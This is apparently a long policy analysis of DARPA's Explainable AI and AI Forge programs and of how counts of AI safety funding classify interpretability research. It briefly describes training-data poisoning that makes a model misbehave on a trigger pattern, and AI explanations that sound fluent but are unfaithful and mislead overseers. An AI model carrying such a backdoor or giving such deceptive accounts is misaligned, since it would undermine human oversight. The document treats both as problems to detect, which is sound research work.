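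The bank could apply this standard to its own auditor. It could train several copies of its model on files in which an invented clerk's name appears on most defaults, and several more on files without that name. The auditor would examine all the copies without knowing which were which. If the auditor detected reliance on the name in most of the copies trained with it, and raised few false alarms about the others, the bank would have good reason to believe a report that its real model relied on Marsh. It would have less reason to trust a report that the model had no other faults, because such faults might be quite unlike the planted one.

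## Two DARPA programs: Explainable AI and AI Forge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, has run two programs on understanding AI systems. In Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, DARPA mainly wanted explanations that would help people use a system well. In AI Forge, launched in June 2026, it also wants accounts of a model's internal workings that hold up when tested. DARPA has therefore moved some way from the bank employee's question toward the auditor's, though the two programs overlap.

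### The analyst and the operator

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended reader of an explanation as an end user who depends on a system's recommendations, decisions or actions. David Gunning created the program and managed it until 2019.

One example is an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of images and video for suspicious activity. The software raises many false alarms and can become less accurate as the data change. The analyst has to decide which alerts to report as evidence and which to investigate further. The other example is someone who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and needs to know which missions it can handle. DARPA wanted such people to be able to tell why a system made one choice and not another, when it would succeed or fail, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors.

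Both are operators, like the bank employee with a pile of loan files. The program did not aim to explain anything to affected people, such as someone who comes under suspicion because of a false alarm. That person would benefit only if the explanation led the analyst to dismiss the alarm.

DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" partly to emphasize the psychology of explanation. Early AI systems reasoned by logical rules and could list every step, which is about as faithful as an explanation can be. But Gunning and Aha note that users needed more than a summary of a system's inner workings. The EU's Court of Justice later similarly concluded that giving an applicant a correct but unreadable formula was not enough.

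### Eleven teams and three strategies

In May 2017, eleven teams began building explainable systems. Five worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a notional graph, based on expectation rather than measurements, that puts deep learning at one extreme and decision trees at the other. The program aimed to give developers better options along the whole range through three strategies.

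"Interpretable models" meant building models with a more readable structure from the start. "Model induction" meant experimenting on a finished model from outside and fitting a simpler one to its behavior, as LIME does. "Deep explanation" meant changing a neural network to learn features that were easier to explain, or adding a component that generated explanations.

As one version of deep explanation, Gunning and Aha suggest extending image-captioning methods to train a second network that generates explanations without explicitly identifying the features the original network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about a component trained on human justifications applies to this second network. It could learn to write that a video shows two trucks being loaded even if the trucks had not triggered the alert, and an analyst would still find the explanation convincing.

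The team from the University of California, Berkeley, treated accuracy and usefulness as separate problems. It planned first to generate accurate explanations of the AI model's behavior, which it called "reflexive" because they took no account of the user. It would then use a model of the user's beliefs to choose among them, and it called the chosen explanations "rational." This resembles Herman's advice to build a descriptive explanation before adapting it to its readers. Even if every explanation is accurate, a system with a model of an analyst's beliefs could keep selecting explanations that fit those beliefs and leave out the ones that would surprise the analyst.

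### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha write that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that what counts is how much an explanation helps its user. The program therefore relied on psychological experiments. Its initial framework had four main measures:

- satisfaction, meaning how clear and useful people found the explanation
- the user's mental model, which researchers could test by asking what the system would do next
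- performance on the task
- whether users trusted the system when they should

Teams could earn "extra credit" if users were able to identify and correct the system's errors.

IHMC linked these measures in a chain. An explanation changes the user's mental model, which affects how well the user performs, and all of this affects trust. Measuring each one separately helps distinguish a user who learned something from one who merely liked the explanation.

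The evaluation plan compared four conditions. Suppose that analysts judge 100 alerts in each, with these invented results:

| Condition | What the analyst gets | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Alerts from a leading system that can't explain itself | 74 |
| Without explanation | Alerts from the explainable system | 70 |
| Partial explanation | The same alerts with a heat map | 71 |
| With explanation | The same alerts with a heat map and a sentence | 80 |

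Analysts made ten more correct judgments here with explanations than without them, nearly all of them after the sentence was added to the heat map. The net gain over the control was only six, because without explanations, analysts did worse with the explainable system than with the control. That may be because the explainable system's model was less accurate. A study without the control would overstate the benefit of switching systems.

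None of these comparisons shows whether the sentence is true of the model. The sentence might help only because it makes analysts look at the alert for longer. A fifth condition with empty or false sentences, like the placebo explanations in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition study, would help to test this. The plan Gunning and Aha describe doesn't include one, though individual teams could have added it.

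The mental-model test comes closer to measuring faithfulness. If analysts believe the system detects trucks when it really detects loading ramps, they will wrongly predict its output for a truck on an open road. But if every truck in the test stands beside a ramp, the false explanation will still lead to correct predictions. IHMC seems to have been aware of this problem, since it wanted users to explore boundary cases, where a system is close to failing, and ways to fool a neural network.

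In 2021, the program's managers and its chief evaluator, Eric Vorm, reviewed its results in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. About 12,700 people had taken part in the teams' user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 (85%) took part unsupervised, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

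This was an unusually large amount of testing for a field that often judged explanations by eye. But most people on such websites are not intelligence analysts, and Han and colleagues' experiment with doctors and students suggests that experts can respond to an explanation quite differently from laypeople. The results are therefore better evidence about people in general than about the readers DARPA had in mind.

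DARPA had planned to test all the program's teams on one of two common problems, but decided it would learn more by letting them work on a variety. This broadened the research and probably made it harder to tell which team's method was best. Vorm's group instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user study, including its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. A high score meant the study was sound, so a team could earn one even if its explanations did not help.

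### Work that does not fit the label

The Explainable AI program funded some work other than explanations for users, such as network dissection, which examines what the internal units of an image model respond to.

The method starts with a large set of images in which people have labeled every region by what it shows, such as "wheel" or "road". Researchers run the images through the model and mark the regions where a given unit is highly active. They then compare these regions with the ones labeled for each concept:

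overlap = area both active and labeled / area active, labeled or both

The concept with the greatest overlap becomes the unit's label, provided the overlap is large enough. Suppose a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels, people have labeled 1,500 pixels as "wheel", and 750 pixels are in both groups. The overlap is 750 / 1,750, or 0.43. If people have labeled 6,000 pixels as "road" and the unit is highly active on 200 of them, that overlap is 200 / 6,800, or 0.03. "Wheel" is therefore the better label.

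ERASER uses the same ratio to measure plausibility. But in network dissection, people label what is in the picture, not what they think should decide the answer, so the ratio describes what the unit responds to.

The label still doesn't show that the model uses the unit for any particular decision. To find out, researchers have to alter the unit and see how the output changes. In related work on image-generating models, which the program also supported, researchers switched off units associated with trees, and trees disappeared from the generated pictures. This is mechanistic interpretability by the usual definition, and its results suit a researcher or developer better than an analyst under time pressure.

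A second example is an interactive debugging tool that helps overseers find poisoned training data. An attacker can poison a model by slipping altered examples into its training set, so that it later misbehaves when its input contains a certain pattern. The researchers applied the tool to data from TrojAI, a program on such attacks run by the US intelligence services' research agency.

Charles River Analytics, working with the University of Massachusetts and Brown University, combined both purposes in one project. According to Gunning and Aha, its system looked inside a model for concepts the user had defined, ran experiments with each concept included or removed, and built a causal model from the results. It then turned the causal model into a story the user could follow. An operator would read the story, and an overseer could repeat the experiments behind it. Like TCAV, the system can reveal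 only the influence of concepts that someone has defined.

### What the managers concluded in 2021

The 2021 retrospective found no universal solution for explanation, because different users need different explanations. It gives the example of a doctor who has to explain a diagnosis to a colleague, a patient or a medical review board. The patient is one of the few affected people mentioned in the program's literature. Its authors hoped that future systems might automatically adapt their explanations to each kind of user, but thought this was far beyond the methods of the time.

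During the program, training a system to produce explanations sometimes improved its performance by giving it more information to learn from, so the expected conflict between accuracy and explainability did not always occur. IHMC could describe how people understand explanations but could not turn the description into a working computational model. The Berkeley team found that people trusted a system more if it could also take their advice, which is an improvement only if the system deserves the additional trust.

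The authors also wrote that "the AI apocalypse has faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity," contrasting the mood of 2021 with that of 2015, when the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence. The remark fits a program that typically dealt with systems that made mistakes and users who could not tell when. DARPA had not designed it mainly to find out whether a model was hiding something from its developers. The remark does not mean that the authors considered AI safe to use without checks.

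### From explanation to operational interpretability

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and in collaboration with the federal center for AI standards. The White House called for such a program in its 2025 AI Action Plan. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important research problems.

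DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report for university researchers, covers interpretability, the control of AI systems, and their resistance to attack. In interpretability, DARPA wants to move beyond explanations in routine settings to what it calls "operational interpretability". It wants methods that work at scale, can be verified, suit the roles of particular users, and help personnel anticipate failures. It also wants benchmarks based on real missions to test whether the methods work.

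The first version of the report divides the research into five challenges:

| Challenge | What researchers should make possible |
|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Identifying the internal mechanisms that cause a decision and predicting how they will behave |
| Black-box analysis of long failures | Tracing a failure to its cause after many steps, without access to the model's internals |
| Automated interpretability | Producing verified explanations for different users without an expert analyzing each case |
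| Interpretability of agents | Reconstructing why a system took a whole sequence of actions |
| Evaluation for scientific discovery | Checking scientific results from systems that surpass human experts |

The black-box challenge shows that, for DARPA, oversight doesn't always require access to a model's weights. Suppose an AI agent that manages supplies orders the wrong fuel at step 40 because it relied on an outdated stock figure at step 6. An accurate explanation of step 40 alone might be only that the agent expected a shortage. To find the root cause, an investigator could replay the log with the correct figure at step 6 and check whether the agent still orders the wrong fuel. Because an agent may act differently on each run, the investigator would have to do many replays with each figure. DARPA therefore wants tools that keep verifiable records from the start.

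DARPA wants operators of AI agents to be able to "fully trace" how an agent forms goals, plans, uses tools and updates its memory. This is far beyond current methods, which often can't explain even a single answer. More modestly, DARPA also suggests that researchers look for behavioral "fingerprints" that identify common failures or link strange behavior to a particular part of the training.

### Causes and correlations

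DARPA criticizes many current methods for providing only correlational insight, such as "this feature mattered". It wants testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress, and how the model's logic changes during operation.

A hypothetical model that searches aerial images for supply convoys illustrates what the stronger claim adds. Researchers take 100 images that the model has flagged and examine two of its internal features. For each feature, they record how often it is active, then switch it off and run the model again.

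| Internal feature | Active on | Still flagged with the feature off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Covered truck" | 92 images | 90 images | 10 |
| "Fresh tire tracks" | 70 images | 35 images | 65 |

The model depends much more on the tire tracks than on "covered truck," even though "covered truck" has the stronger association with its alerts and an analyst would readily accept it as the reason for them. We can therefore predict something the correlation would not suggest, that the model will miss many convoys on paved roads or after heavy rain, even when the trucks are in plain view.

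An overseer can test the prediction by editing the tracks out of some images and leaving the trucks in. This second test is worthwhile because other parts of the model may have compensated when the researchers switched a feature off, so the covered trucks might matter more than the loss of ten suggests.

DARPA says that causal methods should give operators the "precise diagnostic visibility" needed for oversight. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, uses the same phrase in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) to describe the program's remedy for opaque decisions, and adds that the remedy will enable "auditable AI".

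The word "operators" covers two jobs. An analyst with a queue of alerts needs to know quickly whether to believe the next one, and a warning such as "unreliable after rain" may be enough. Someone also has to establish that the warning is true, which could require switching off features in thousands of images. DARPA doesn't say whether it expects the same person to do both. If analysts had to inspect the internal mechanisms, they might misread them, as the data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues misread much simpler charts.

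### "Fluent but unfaithful narratives"

Experts can't analyze every AI decision by hand, but DARPA warns that simply automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. It therefore wants automated explanations to be continuously verified, so that helpful-looking explanations don't deceive people or introduce new errors.

The same challenge calls for systems that turn a model's behavior into explanations for "distinct user roles". The 2021 retrospective described such adaptation as far out of reach. Language models have since made part of it easy, because they can rewrite any account for an analyst, a commander or an engineer within seconds. They can rewrite a false account just as well, so checking that an explanation is accurate before adapting it has become more important.

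DARPA lets the researchers choose how to verify explanations. Another language model could check whether an explanation is clear and consistent with the image, but without information about how the first model worked, it could judge only whether the explanation is plausible. A better check would be to remove the evidence that the explanation cites, such as the covered trucks, and run the first model again to see whether its output changes.

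Such checks use computing power, and an operator may not have time to wait for them. Testing 10,000 explanations a day with 20 extra model runs each would add 200,000 runs a day. Checking only a sample would take fewer runs and would probably still reveal that the explanations regularly confused trucks with tire tracks, but it could easily miss one false explanation of an important decision.

### How the programs differ

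| | Explainable AI (2017–2021) | AI Forge's interpretability research (from 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | People who use a system's output, such as analysts and operators | Operators, and those who audit systems or investigate failures |
| Object explained | Single decisions, and a system's strengths, weaknesses and likely behavior | Internal mechanisms, and the behavior of agents over many steps |
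| Test of success | Experiments on users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust | Testable causal claims, and benchmarks based on missions |
| Response to an unfaithful explanation | No separate check in the general framework, but wrong predictions by users might reveal it | Continuous verification of automated explanations |

The last row shows the largest change. Explainable AI counted a false explanation as a failure if it made users perform worse or misjudge the system, whereas AI Forge should count it as a failure even if users like it and do well with it. Explainable AI's tests are still necessary, because a verified causal account could be useless to an analyst who doesn't understand it. DARPA's report on AI Forge says much less about testing explanations on people than Gunning and Aha did.

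AI Forge is for operators as well as overseers. DARPA says on its program page that it wants AI to be "understandable to its operators". It wanted much the same in 2017, but now it also wants the operator's explanation to be verified. This seems right, because an analyst who acts on a false explanation can harm someone.

Neither program set out to give explanations to the people these systems might harm, such as someone wrongly identified as a threat. DARPA does want failures to be traceable so that someone can be held accountable, which could help those people.

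### The second cycle

DARPA revises AI Forge's challenges about every six months. By late November 2026, the number of interpretability challenges had fallen from five to two: "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", according to *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* by GovSignals, which runs the program's website. The guiding question is now whether researchers can detect failures early enough to act, and establish what caused them and how to correct them.

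This brings the research closer to what an overseer needs. Neither title refers to explanations for different users, but the detailed challenges may still include them. The evaluation of scientific results, which had little to do with how a model works, is now part of a new research area called AI Assurance. The standards center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

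AI Forge has no research results yet. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026, but no active projects or published outcomes. The first round of applications had closed by then. Neither DARPA's program page in October nor the GovSignals site in late November listed any awards.

In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, the agency expected to make several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. GovSignals lists a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, excluding computing costs. A Department of War press release, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists AI Forge at $40 million. That would fund 26 projects at the first-round limit across all research areas. The release doesn't give a separate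 figure for interpretability.

The share will depend partly on what universities propose. Each may submit only one application per round, on a single challenge, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and control has to choose between them.

Limited access to models could also constrain the research. DARPA promises universities access to the most advanced models, and Marge lists "frontier model credits" among the program's resources. Such credits normally pay for a model's outputs, not for access to its weights. With outputs alone, researchers could study how an agent fails over many steps, but they couldn't switch off a feature and see whether a decision changes. Unless the companies offer more access, researchers who want to make causal claims about internal mechanisms will have to use openly released models and then find a way to show that their methods also work on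 the closed ones.

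## How counts of AI safety funding treat explainability

Anyone who adds up spending on AI safety has to decide whether to include DARPA's two programs. AI Forge's interpretability research probably belongs in the total. The Explainable AI program is harder to classify because it mostly served users but also funded some work on models' internals, such as network dissection.

Most published counts put interpretability and explainability in one category. This usually suits the question the count was meant to answer, but it causes errors when someone else treats the category's total as spending on understanding models for oversight and compares it with spending on making AI more capable.

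### Two percent of NSF's AI grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the academic AI research in the United States, but it had published no overview of how much of this money goes to making AI trustworthy. *Trust Issues*, by the science policy nonprofit Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives an estimate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. FAS searched NSF's award database for grants from NSF's computer science directorate that mentioned terms such as "machine learning". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year, many of which had little to do with AI. FAS drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, discarded those that were not about AI, and sorted the rest by their main purpose.

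| Main purpose of the grant | Share of AI grant money |
|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% |
| Interpretability and explainability | About 2% |
| Fairness | About 2% |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, 5% to 6% by 2022 |
| All four together | Usually 10% to 15% |

The remaining money went to making AI more capable or applying it in other fields.

FAS counted a project as interpretability if it aimed to improve understanding of how models make decisions, either by explaining existing models or by training new ones that are easier to understand. Its example is a project that identifies which features of a résumé raise or lower the score a ranking algorithm gives it. A job applicant could use that result to improve a résumé, an employer to decide whether to rely on the ranking, and a regulator to check whether the algorithm penalizes women. FAS did not need to separate these uses, because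 it wanted to know how much NSF spends on trustworthy AI and all of them could help make AI trustworthy. It put "safety" in the same category as robustness and never presented the 2% as spending on oversight.

The 2% is also based on very few grants. If all 500 grants in the sample had been about AI and of equal size, 2% would be ten grants, and with sampling error the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. The actual number of interpretability grants was probably below ten, so reclassifying one could change the estimate by a tenth or more. FAS tells readers to treat its figures cautiously and warns that abstracts may omit aims described in the full application.

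The 2% covers only AI grants from one NSF directorate, while the nearly $800 million a year that FAS says NSF spends on AI research covers the whole agency. Multiplying the two to get about $16 million would therefore not give a sound dollar estimate.

FAS also reports that NSF's programs specifically for trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the $800 million. When FAS read abstracts instead, it found a share four to six times as large. The two shares have different bases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that counting programs by name would miss most of the relevant work.

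### Clusters of papers

Other counts measure publications. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) studied how safety research was developing within AI research as a whole. They chose three areas: robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, which teaches a system what people want instead of specifying it directly. They used a map of scientific literature made by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The map groups papers into clusters by the citations between them.

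They describe interpretability research as helping people understand the inner workings of machine-learning models, which is close to the overseer's question. They add in an endnote that interpretability is sometimes called "explainability". To find research in this area, they searched for "transparency" and any word beginning with "interpretab" or "explainab". The search could therefore pick up a study of whether bank customers like the explanations they receive as easily as a study of a network's internal units.

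Across the three areas, the search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya cut the list to 13 by reading titles, and then to eight by estimating from a sample how many papers in each cluster were relevant. These eight contained 15,197 papers.

Two of the eight groups of papers were about interpretability. One had 3,521 papers on making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret, and Toner and Acharya judged 86% of them relevant. The other had 1,483 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks, and they judged 79% relevant, for a total of about 4,200 relevant papers. They counted a paper as relevant if it aimed to help people understand how AI systems work, whoever those people were. They found this far harder to judge than relevance to robustness.

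The category included research on models' internals. Its most-cited paper by far, from 2014, introduced a way to see what happens deep inside image-recognition networks. But the European Union published almost as much in these clusters as the United States did, and Toner and Acharya suggest the GDPR may be a reason, because researchers expected companies might have to explain automated decisions. If they are right, a law meant for people like the Austrian phone customer helped increase a count of AI safety research.

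The same method also left out work that an overseer might want. One discarded cluster had 548 papers, mostly on language processing, and only about 16% of them seemed relevant. Some of them studied how neural networks represent language, a question much like the ones Anthropic's researchers later asked about Haiku. Toner and Acharya found it hard to tell whether these papers were about understanding models or improving them.

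Toner and Acharya call their work exploratory. They say that their clusters contain some irrelevant papers and that many relevant ones are probably elsewhere on the map. Their 15,000 papers were about 0.8% of the 1.9 million in clusters that were mostly about AI, so they conclude only that safety research "may" make up less than 1% of the total. They do not estimate spending, and a count of papers can't replace such an estimate, because a small user survey and a year of work on tracing a model's computations may each produce one paper.

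### A definition that is broad by design

CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose online *Research Almanac* has the largest count of AI safety articles discussed here. ETO defines AI safety research as work on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. Topics that ordinarily qualify include explainability, robustness, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. ETO excludes most privacy research, although FAS counts it toward trustworthy AI.

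ETO says it deliberately made the definition broad to cover many plausible meanings of the term. It warns readers with a narrower idea of safety, such as those mainly concerned about future systems, that its figures may cover a different body of research. An increase in the total could come entirely from work these readers would not count as safety research, such as studies of heat maps for doctors.

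The current edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly a tenth of all AI research in English over the same years. Safety research was therefore a little under 3% of all AI research.

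ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, based on the previous edition, reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had reported about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022. These totals can't be added, because each edition repeats five of the previous edition's six years. Comparing editions is also risky. The American share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21% between the last two, but part of the fall may come from ETO's improved data on where authors work.

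ETO's *Documentation* explains that staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. They used these labels, and rules based on keywords and other clues, to develop a computer classifier that sorted the rest. When other CSET researchers independently applied the same written definition to 256 of the articles, they agreed with the first reader 75% of the time.

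In ETO's own test, 73.1% of the articles the classifier selected were about safety, and it found 79.8% of the safety articles. If the same rates held for the whole literature, then of every 1,000 articles it selected, 731 would be about safety and 269 would not, and it would have missed another 185 safety articles. The true number would be 916, so the total of 1,000 would be only 9% too high even though more than a quarter of the articles in it did not belong. The total is close because the two kinds of error happen to partly offset each other, which they may not do within a single topic.

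Two counts can reach similar totals while measuring different things. ETO's *Who cares about trust* describes a separate search for research on "trustworthy AI", which found 29,858 articles over five years in 18 clusters. The Almanac's five-year figure for AI safety was then about 30,000. ETO cautions that the two definitions overlap only partly.

### Leaving explainability out

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count from 2026, puts explainability and safety in separate classes. It used a language model to assign each of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences to one of four classes, based on title and abstract. The AI safety class covered the safety of the most advanced models and the danger that they pursue the wrong goals. Explainable AI was in a second class, with truthfulness and reliability. The other two classes were for ethics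 and fairness, and for general capabilities.

Safety had 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, and its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic within safety, with 657 papers. This figure is closer to a measure of oversight research than those in the other counts, but the boundary, described in the count as "inherently fuzzy", depends on how a language model classifies an abstract. Much safety research also never appears at these conferences.

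| Count | Unit | Explainability | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | Grant money | Combined with interpretability | Included | Included |
| Toner and Acharya | Papers | Combined with interpretability | Not searched for | Not searched for |
| ETO | Papers | Included | Included | Mostly excluded |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers | In a separate class | In a separate class | No category of its own |

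Only FAS counts money, so anyone who wants a spending ratio has to start from its figures or collect new ones.

### From a total to a ratio

Suppose someone uses the FAS shares to compare NSF's spending on overseeing AI with its spending on developing AI. Out of every $100 in AI grants, about $2 goes to interpretability and explainability. If the four trustworthy-AI categories together receive $12, which is within FAS's range, the other $88 goes to capabilities and applications.

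Nobody knows how much of the $2 is for overseers. The shares in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on the answer:

| Assumed share for overseers | Money for overseers | Ratio to the $88 | Ratio if the $6 for robustness also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.20 | 1 to 440 | 1 to 14.2 |
| 50% | $1.00 | 1 to 88 | 1 to 12.6 |
| 100% | $2.00 | 1 to 44 | 1 to 11.0 |

Anyone who counts the whole $2 as money for understanding models is assuming the last row, perhaps without noticing. If the first row is closer to the truth, they have overstated that money tenfold.

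The last column varies much less, because robustness funding is three times the entire interpretability budget. The problem therefore has little effect on a broad safety total. It matters more to the many people who quote an interpretability figure because they want to know whether research on understanding models is keeping up with the models.

### Errors in both directions

The label can make the oversight figure too low as well as too high, because some research on models' internals has a different label and isn't counted.

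Whether a count of AI safety funding classifies interpretability research correctly depends on how its categories are defined. FAS combines explainability with interpretability, so it would have put a grant for network dissection in the right category. But a count that treated explainable AI as a separate subject and sorted whole programs by name would omit everything DARPA's Explainable AI program funded, including network dissection and the tool for finding poisoned training data.

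Research on internals can also be a project's secondary aim. For example, FAS would count a new method that performs better on a benchmark and is also easier to interpret under capabilities. When FAS included projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI, their share of funding rose to roughly 18%. Counting these grants in full would overstate spending on the secondary aim, since only part of each grant pays for it, but excluding them would omit that spending entirely.

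Both errors fit into one formula. Let *L* be the total under the interpretability label, *s* the share of it that is for overseers, *m* the money for overseers' research that the count has put under capabilities or applications, and *C* the total for those two categories. Then

corrected ratio = (*s* · *L* + *m*) / (*C* − *m*)

With *L* = $2, *C* = $88 and an assumed *m* of $1, the ratio is 1 to 73 if a tenth of the labeled money is for overseers, 1 to 43.5 if half is, and 1 to 29 if all of it is. The ratio for half is almost the same as the 1 to 44 that someone would get by counting only the labeled money, and all of it, because the two errors cancel out. But in that case half the labeled money is for other readers, so a funder who used the list of grants to decide which groups to support would choose badly.

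Comparisons over time can also be misleading. Suppose a new law leads researchers to write many more proposals about explanations for customers, and total funding labeled "interpretability" doubles from $2 to $4. If funding for research that helps overseers understand models stays at $1, its share falls from 50% to 25%, while a chart of the labeled total shows rapid growth.

### Sorting projects by their use

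Reading the project description with three questions in mind would separate most of this money:

- Who will use the result?
- What counts as success?
- Would the project still succeed if its explanation pleased readers but misdescribed the model?

A project belongs in the oversight figure if its users are developers, auditors or regulators looking for misbehavior, and if it would count as a failure when its account of the model was false. A project that measured only the bank employees' satisfaction would not qualify, because it could count as a success even if its tool gave the rent as the reason instead of Marsh.

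The last question is not enough by itself, because affected people are also entitled to true reasons. A project to make credit notices more accurate would fail if the notices misdescribed the model, but it belongs with explanations for affected people because its users are applicants. A tool for auditors has the right users for oversight, but if its makers only ask auditors whether they found it helpful, the evaluation would not reveal a false explanation. The tool should then stay out of the oversight figure until the makers add a better test.

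NSF announced $20 million for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to the program's synopsis, safety may require new ways to reverse-engineer and inspect the internal logic of trained models to identify unexpected behavior that black-box testing could not find. Money for this research is fairly easy to count as oversight funding, because the research is meant to help people checking a model find such behavior, and an appealing but false explanation would not do that. The program also covers other ways of making systems safe, so counting the whole $20 million as interpretability would be wrong.

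OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, announced in December 2023, also have a clear user. OpenAI offered $10 million for technical safety research on topics including interpretability and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Whether a particular project could succeed even if its explanations were false depends on how the researchers planned to test their results, so someone would have to read the proposals to find out.

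The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NSF funds, can't be sorted as a whole. "Trustworthy" covers all four of the FAS categories, so readers can't tell much from the name about who will use any particular result. Its seed grants, which support small early projects, need sorting one at a time. For example, a project that studied whether explanations lead people to trust a system only when it is right would count as research for users. A false explanation could achieve that useful goal, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented highlighting system did. A project that looked for the part of a model responsible for a biased output, and checked the finding by altering that part, could count as oversight.

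The test cannot settle how to count the doctoral centers funded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for 10 to 15 centers to train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. One area is responsible and trustworthy AI, where UKRI wants systems that work "in a way we understand, trust, and can investigate if they fail". That description covers both users, who have to trust a system, and overseers, who have to investigate it. UKRI also committed the money before most of the students had chosen a topic, so nobody could yet say who would use the research or how its success would be judged.

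Any fixed split of this money would be a guess. Someone counting safety funding could list it as unsorted and return to it when the students have finished their theses. Even then, £117 million is far too high a starting point, because the centers also cover uses of AI in health, agriculture, defense and other fields.

Applying the test to existing counts would not take long. FAS has already read all 500 abstracts in its sample, and at most about ten would need the three questions. FAS published its list of grants, so others could do this too. The test is harder to apply when a public abstract doesn't explain how the researchers will judge their results. Whoever does the count could ask the grant holders, and two people should sort each project independently. ETO's readers disagreed about a quarter of their articles when answering a simpler question, so some disagreement is likely here too,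 and a count should report how much.

### What safety includes

Some researchers would object to counting only explainability work for overseers as "safety". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad meaning of the term. They think that tying AI safety to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons. They say it can also mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt those threats to resist safety measures in general.

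They support this with a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The papers deal largely with practical problems such as noisy data, adversarial attacks and the lack of monitoring. One of their two examples of influential work on monitoring is Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. That paper is usually considered explainable AI, but it would pass the sorting test because it is about whether an explanation is true of the model.

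The review is weaker evidence for including explanations to affected people. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" and excluded those that applied only to one field. A study of how banks explain refused loans would fit the broad meaning of AI safety they recommend, but it would probably have contained none of those words and applied only to one field.

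In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue more generally that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. On this view, a wrongly refused loan is a harm, and an explanation that lets the applicant correct the file reduces it. Unlike Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, they don't want to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, but both papers define it to cover far more than catastrophes.

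People can accept a broad total for AI safety funding and still want a separate figure for the oversight of advanced AI, because the total doesn't show how spending on that oversight is changing. If spending on all safety research grew from $20 million to $30 million while spending on understanding the most capable models fell from $5 million to $4 million, the total would look reassuring to a government worried about those models. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* is useful to these readers because it separates explainable AI and fairness from safety, even if they disagree with its names for the categories.

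Each side can also point to a problem with the other's definition. A funder could use a narrow definition to claim that research on unfair refusals has nothing to do with safety and stop funding it, while a company could use a broad one to count its spending on friendlier customer explanations as safety spending.

Sorting projects by user does not quite give the separate figure that the second group wants. The bank's auditor is an overseer, but a loan model is not advanced AI in the second group's sense, and finding Marsh would mainly help applicants. A count for this group therefore has to record the kind of model each project studies as well as its intended users. The example also shows that research for overseers can protect affected people.

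Much of the dispute over the word would lose its point if counts reported two figures, a broad one for all research on making AI safe or trustworthy and a narrower one for oversight. With the FAS shares and an invented split of the interpretability money, a report could look like this:

| Spending per $100 of AI grants | Amount |
|---|---|
| All research on trustworthy AI | $12.00 |
| Interpretability and explainability, included above | $2.00 |
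| – for overseers | $0.80 |
| – for users and affected people | $0.70 |
| – unsorted | $0.50 |

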